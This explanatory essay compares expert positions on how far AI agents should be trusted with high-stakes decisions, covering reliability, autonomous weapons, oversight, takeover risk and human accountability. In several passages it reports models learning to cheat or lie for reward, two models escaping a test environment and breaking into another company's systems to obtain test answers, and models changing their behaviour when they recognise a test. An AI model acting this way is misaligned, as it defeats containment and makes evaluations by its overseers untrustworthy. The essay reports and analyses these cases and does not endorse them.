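In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. New methods can appear suddenly, but companies need time to turn them into products, and customers need longer still to reorganise their work. They expect adoption to stay slow where mistakes do serious harm.

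Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and make decisions about them. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used the kind of model behind today's agents. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because testers can't foresee how a complex model will fail. For example, a tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting infections that doctors had already found.

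This gives the capability answer only ambiguous support. Simple models are also easier for people to understand and check, which helps oversight, and the essay says that regulation often enforces the slow pace. The list also covers systems that make predictions about people, which are different from an agent that pays invoices.

In *New Paper*, a February 2026 blog post about the Princeton study that found reliability lagging behind accuracy, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents acting alone in high-stakes settings need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before unpredictable errors stop mattering. That range is plausible for expensive mistakes. In the earlier invoice example, when an error cost $1,000,000, review was worthwhile up to about 99.997% accuracy.

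They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. A straight-line projection of their results would give perfect reliability within three years, but they expect, without claiming to have shown, that each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the last. So if getting from 90% to 99% takes two years, getting from 99% to 99.999% would take another six. Neither sells models, but they have a stake in their framework, which they are turning into a book.

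### Two reasons for refusing autonomous weapons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's best systems are "simply not reliable enough" and that the weapons would need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". If he means that both reliability and guardrails are necessary, improving only one wouldn't change his answer.

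Amodei doesn't object to these weapons in principle. He says they may prove critical for national defence, and he offered to help the US Department of War make them more reliable, but it declined. In the same statement, he refuses to allow mass domestic surveillance, which he calls incompatible with democratic values. He worries that AI could combine scattered records of people's movements and web browsing into a complete picture of anyone's life. He doesn't suggest that AI would do this badly, and a more capable model would make his objection stronger.

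Amodei's statement gives no error rate for Claude or for the trained soldiers whose judgement he uses as the standard. But he was speaking against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, since the department had threatened to stop using its models and to label it a "supply chain risk". That makes the refusal more credible, although a reputation for caution may help the company with other customers.

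According to Amodei, the department insisted on being free to put the models to "any lawful use". Someone could hold that position and still agree with him that the weapons would fail, because the position is about whether the government or the supplier should decide how the models are used.

### Oversight that can't keep up

Leaders of AI companies have also warned that people may lose the ability to supervise AI. Pistillo and colleagues, who fear that these companies will hand their own research to misaligned agents, collected several such statements. OpenAI's chief executive told the UN Security Council that AI could develop "so fast that people can no longer follow what's happening". Another statement from the industry was that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

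Such admissions are more believable because they could put customers off. But they also make the products sound powerful, and they support rules that would slow competitors too. The speakers are mostly worried about AI systems that design their successors, so their statements do little to explain why a manufacturer won't let an agent pay its suppliers. Regulators tend to be more specific. Utah's medical licensing board, for instance, objected to particular gaps in the prescription system's information and in how the state had set up the pilot.

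Narayanan and Kapoor, who put reliability first, are as sceptical of human approval as many in the oversight camp. They argue that a person who must approve every action either ends up approving without really checking or loses out to a less safe competitor. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that overseeing agents degrades the overseer. Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods between full approval and none, such as regular audits, monitors that alert a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and actions that people can reverse.

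Narayanan and Kapoor expect these methods to spread mainly through market forces, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Most respondents to the Illumio survey, however, had deployed AI tools before the right safeguards were in place. The essay's best example is self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads the market and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. But many of an agent's mistakes are harder to notice than a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail when companies can pass the cost of accidents to others, and they want regulation to cover those cases.

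### Alignment, where better agents are more worrying

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind today's chatbots, thinks the danger grows as agents improve. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In the first of the 2026 Hinton Lectures, reproduced in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with even a US president powerless to stop them.

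Christiano argues that training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Christiano fears that more capable models would treat people as obstacles or try to seize power, which these models didn't do.

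Christiano himself called the harm so far "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. The incident shows that capable models will sometimes break rules to reach a goal. But his argument depends mostly on models going from stealing test answers to overpowering governments, and the incident doesn't show how likely that is.

Christiano says any number he gives is a subjective opinion. He compares the chance of a takeover to a coin flip, but only if companies develop AI as fast and as easily as they can, which he doesn't expect. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He may have raised those estimates by November, after a month of rapid AI progress in mathematics.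 Even so, "high risk" could mean a chance much closer to 15% than to 50%.

The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who introduced the lecture, said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things". He puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, formerly the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called a 10% figure from Hinton "not grounded on science". There is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate a rate, which is a problem for estimates close to zero as well as for Hinton's.

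Both sides have financial interests. Nvidia grew rich by selling the chips that AI runs on, while some safety organisations raise money, which is easier when the problem seems urgent. Christiano runs a safety organisation, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, an estimate unlikely to attract donors.

If Christiano and Hinton are right, a company shouldn't treat a more capable model as sufficient reason to delegate more. But their argument doesn't explain why companies delegate so little today, because few finance directors restrict their invoice agents out of fear of an AI takeover.

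### Decisions that should stay with people

Some people would keep certain decisions under human control no matter how capable AI agents become. Catholic World News reported that in October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He also said that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. On this view, a person has to answer for a death or a prison sentence, even if an AI agent would make fewer errors.

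People who agree that AI agents should work "under human oversight" could still disagree about what that means. A judge might decide each defendant's sentence herself, approve a sentence drafted by an agent, or only have the power to stop a sentence before it takes effect. The evidence on human reviewers suggests that these arrangements would give judges very different amounts of real control.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, argues mainly from consequences, although its title sounds like a statement of principle. Its central claim is that the more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people. This is partly a factual claim, so evidence could weaken it.

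Strictly requiring a human to decide can do harm. Suppose judges wrongly imprison 100 people a year and an agent would wrongly imprison 20. Keeping the judges would then mean 80 more wrongful imprisonments a year. A defender of the requirement could reply that the agent should advise the judge, but results from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this could lose some of the gain. Many thoughtful people would still want the judge to decide, but they would have to think that accountability is worth some additional mistakes.

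### The case that caution is excessive

The best argument for delegating sooner is that agents should be compared with the people who make the decisions now. Doctors miss diagnoses, clerks pay forged invoices, and delay also harms people. Utah's AI office, for instance, defended its prescription pilot partly by arguing that some people might otherwise not get their prescriptions renewed.

Suppose a benefits office decides 120,000 claims a year and its officials get 1% of them wrong. An agent with a 0.2% error rate would make 240 errors instead of 1,200, so delaying its use by a year would result in 960 avoidable errors. But if the agent gets 5% wrong, using it for every claim would add 4,800 errors a year. If those are the only two possibilities, switching completely would reduce expected errors only if the office was more than 83% sure that the agent's error rate was 0.2%.

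A trial would be much safer. If the agent decided 1,000 claims and officials checked them all carefully, they should find about two errors with the good agent and about 50 with the bad one. The office would soon know which agent it had, and waiting years to start such a trial would be hard to defend. This reasoning works for mistakes that people can find quickly and correct, but it works badly for autonomous weapons or for an agent that behaves well until it has more power.

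Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that government restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than those based on harm that has already happened. Their example is encryption software, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals could use it. The government later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They would rather invest in society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. Their essay is about which models companies may release, so it doesn't settle whether an agent should decide benefit claims.

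BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that even Christiano acknowledged risks in not using AI systems when other companies and countries do.

### Where the experts disagree

The deepest factual disagreement is about whether people can contain a very capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps towards a loss of control: AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and then they use that power against people. They would prevent the first step by limiting what capable systems can reach, and they doubt that alignment alone can prevent the second. By contrast, they say, people who fear superintelligence expect capable systems to gain power whatever anyone does, and so hope that alignment will prevent the second step.

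The Hugging Face break-in partly supports both sides. The models got access that nobody had given them, as Christiano would expect, but tighter containment could have stopped them. The important question is whether containment will improve as fast as models get better at evading it.

They also disagree about how quickly AI will improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example because AI systems start to build better successors. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Infobae reports that Christiano puts the chance of a sustained acceleration at about two thirds.

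Recent events favour Christiano on capability. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. Christiano now says that AI achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. This is weaker evidence about adoption, because a wrong payment does harm that a wrong proof does not. But *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rightly points out that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it may not keep behaving like earlier technologies.

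The disputes over surveillance and prison sentences are mainly about values, and better measurements of agents wouldn't end them. Other disagreements arise because experts use the same word in different senses. When Rabanser and colleagues call an agent reliable, they don't mean that it is aligned, whereas Pistillo and colleagues write of models that "reliably pursue the goals" their developers intend, which is alignment. An agent could therefore be reliable enough to use by Rabanser and colleagues' definition and still be dangerous because it is misaligned.

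### What would change each view

Rabanser and colleagues, unusually, list ways they could be wrong, including that accuracy might rise high enough to make their worry irrelevant. For each of the other experts, the table gives an observation that, judging by their arguments, should change their view.

| View | Observation that should change it |
|---|---|
| Agents are too unreliable for high-stakes work (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Agents make fewer than one error in 1,000 to 100,000 real decisions, depending on the stakes |
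| Autonomous weapons aren't ready (Amodei) | The systems match trained soldiers' judgement in realistic tests, and the guardrails work |
| People can't keep up with agents (AI company leaders) | Reviewers with better tools catch most planted errors even as agents get faster |
| Better agents are more dangerous (Christiano and Hinton) | More capable models break fewer rules, even when cheating would pay and they don't expect anyone to notice |
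| Some decisions belong to people (Pope Leo XIV) | No error rate would be enough |
| Caution is already excessive | Careful trials find that agents cause rare, very large losses that their average scores had hidden |

The evidence that should reassure Christiano and Hinton is especially hard to get. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour in response, so good conduct in a test could mean either that a model is aligned or that it has recognised the test.
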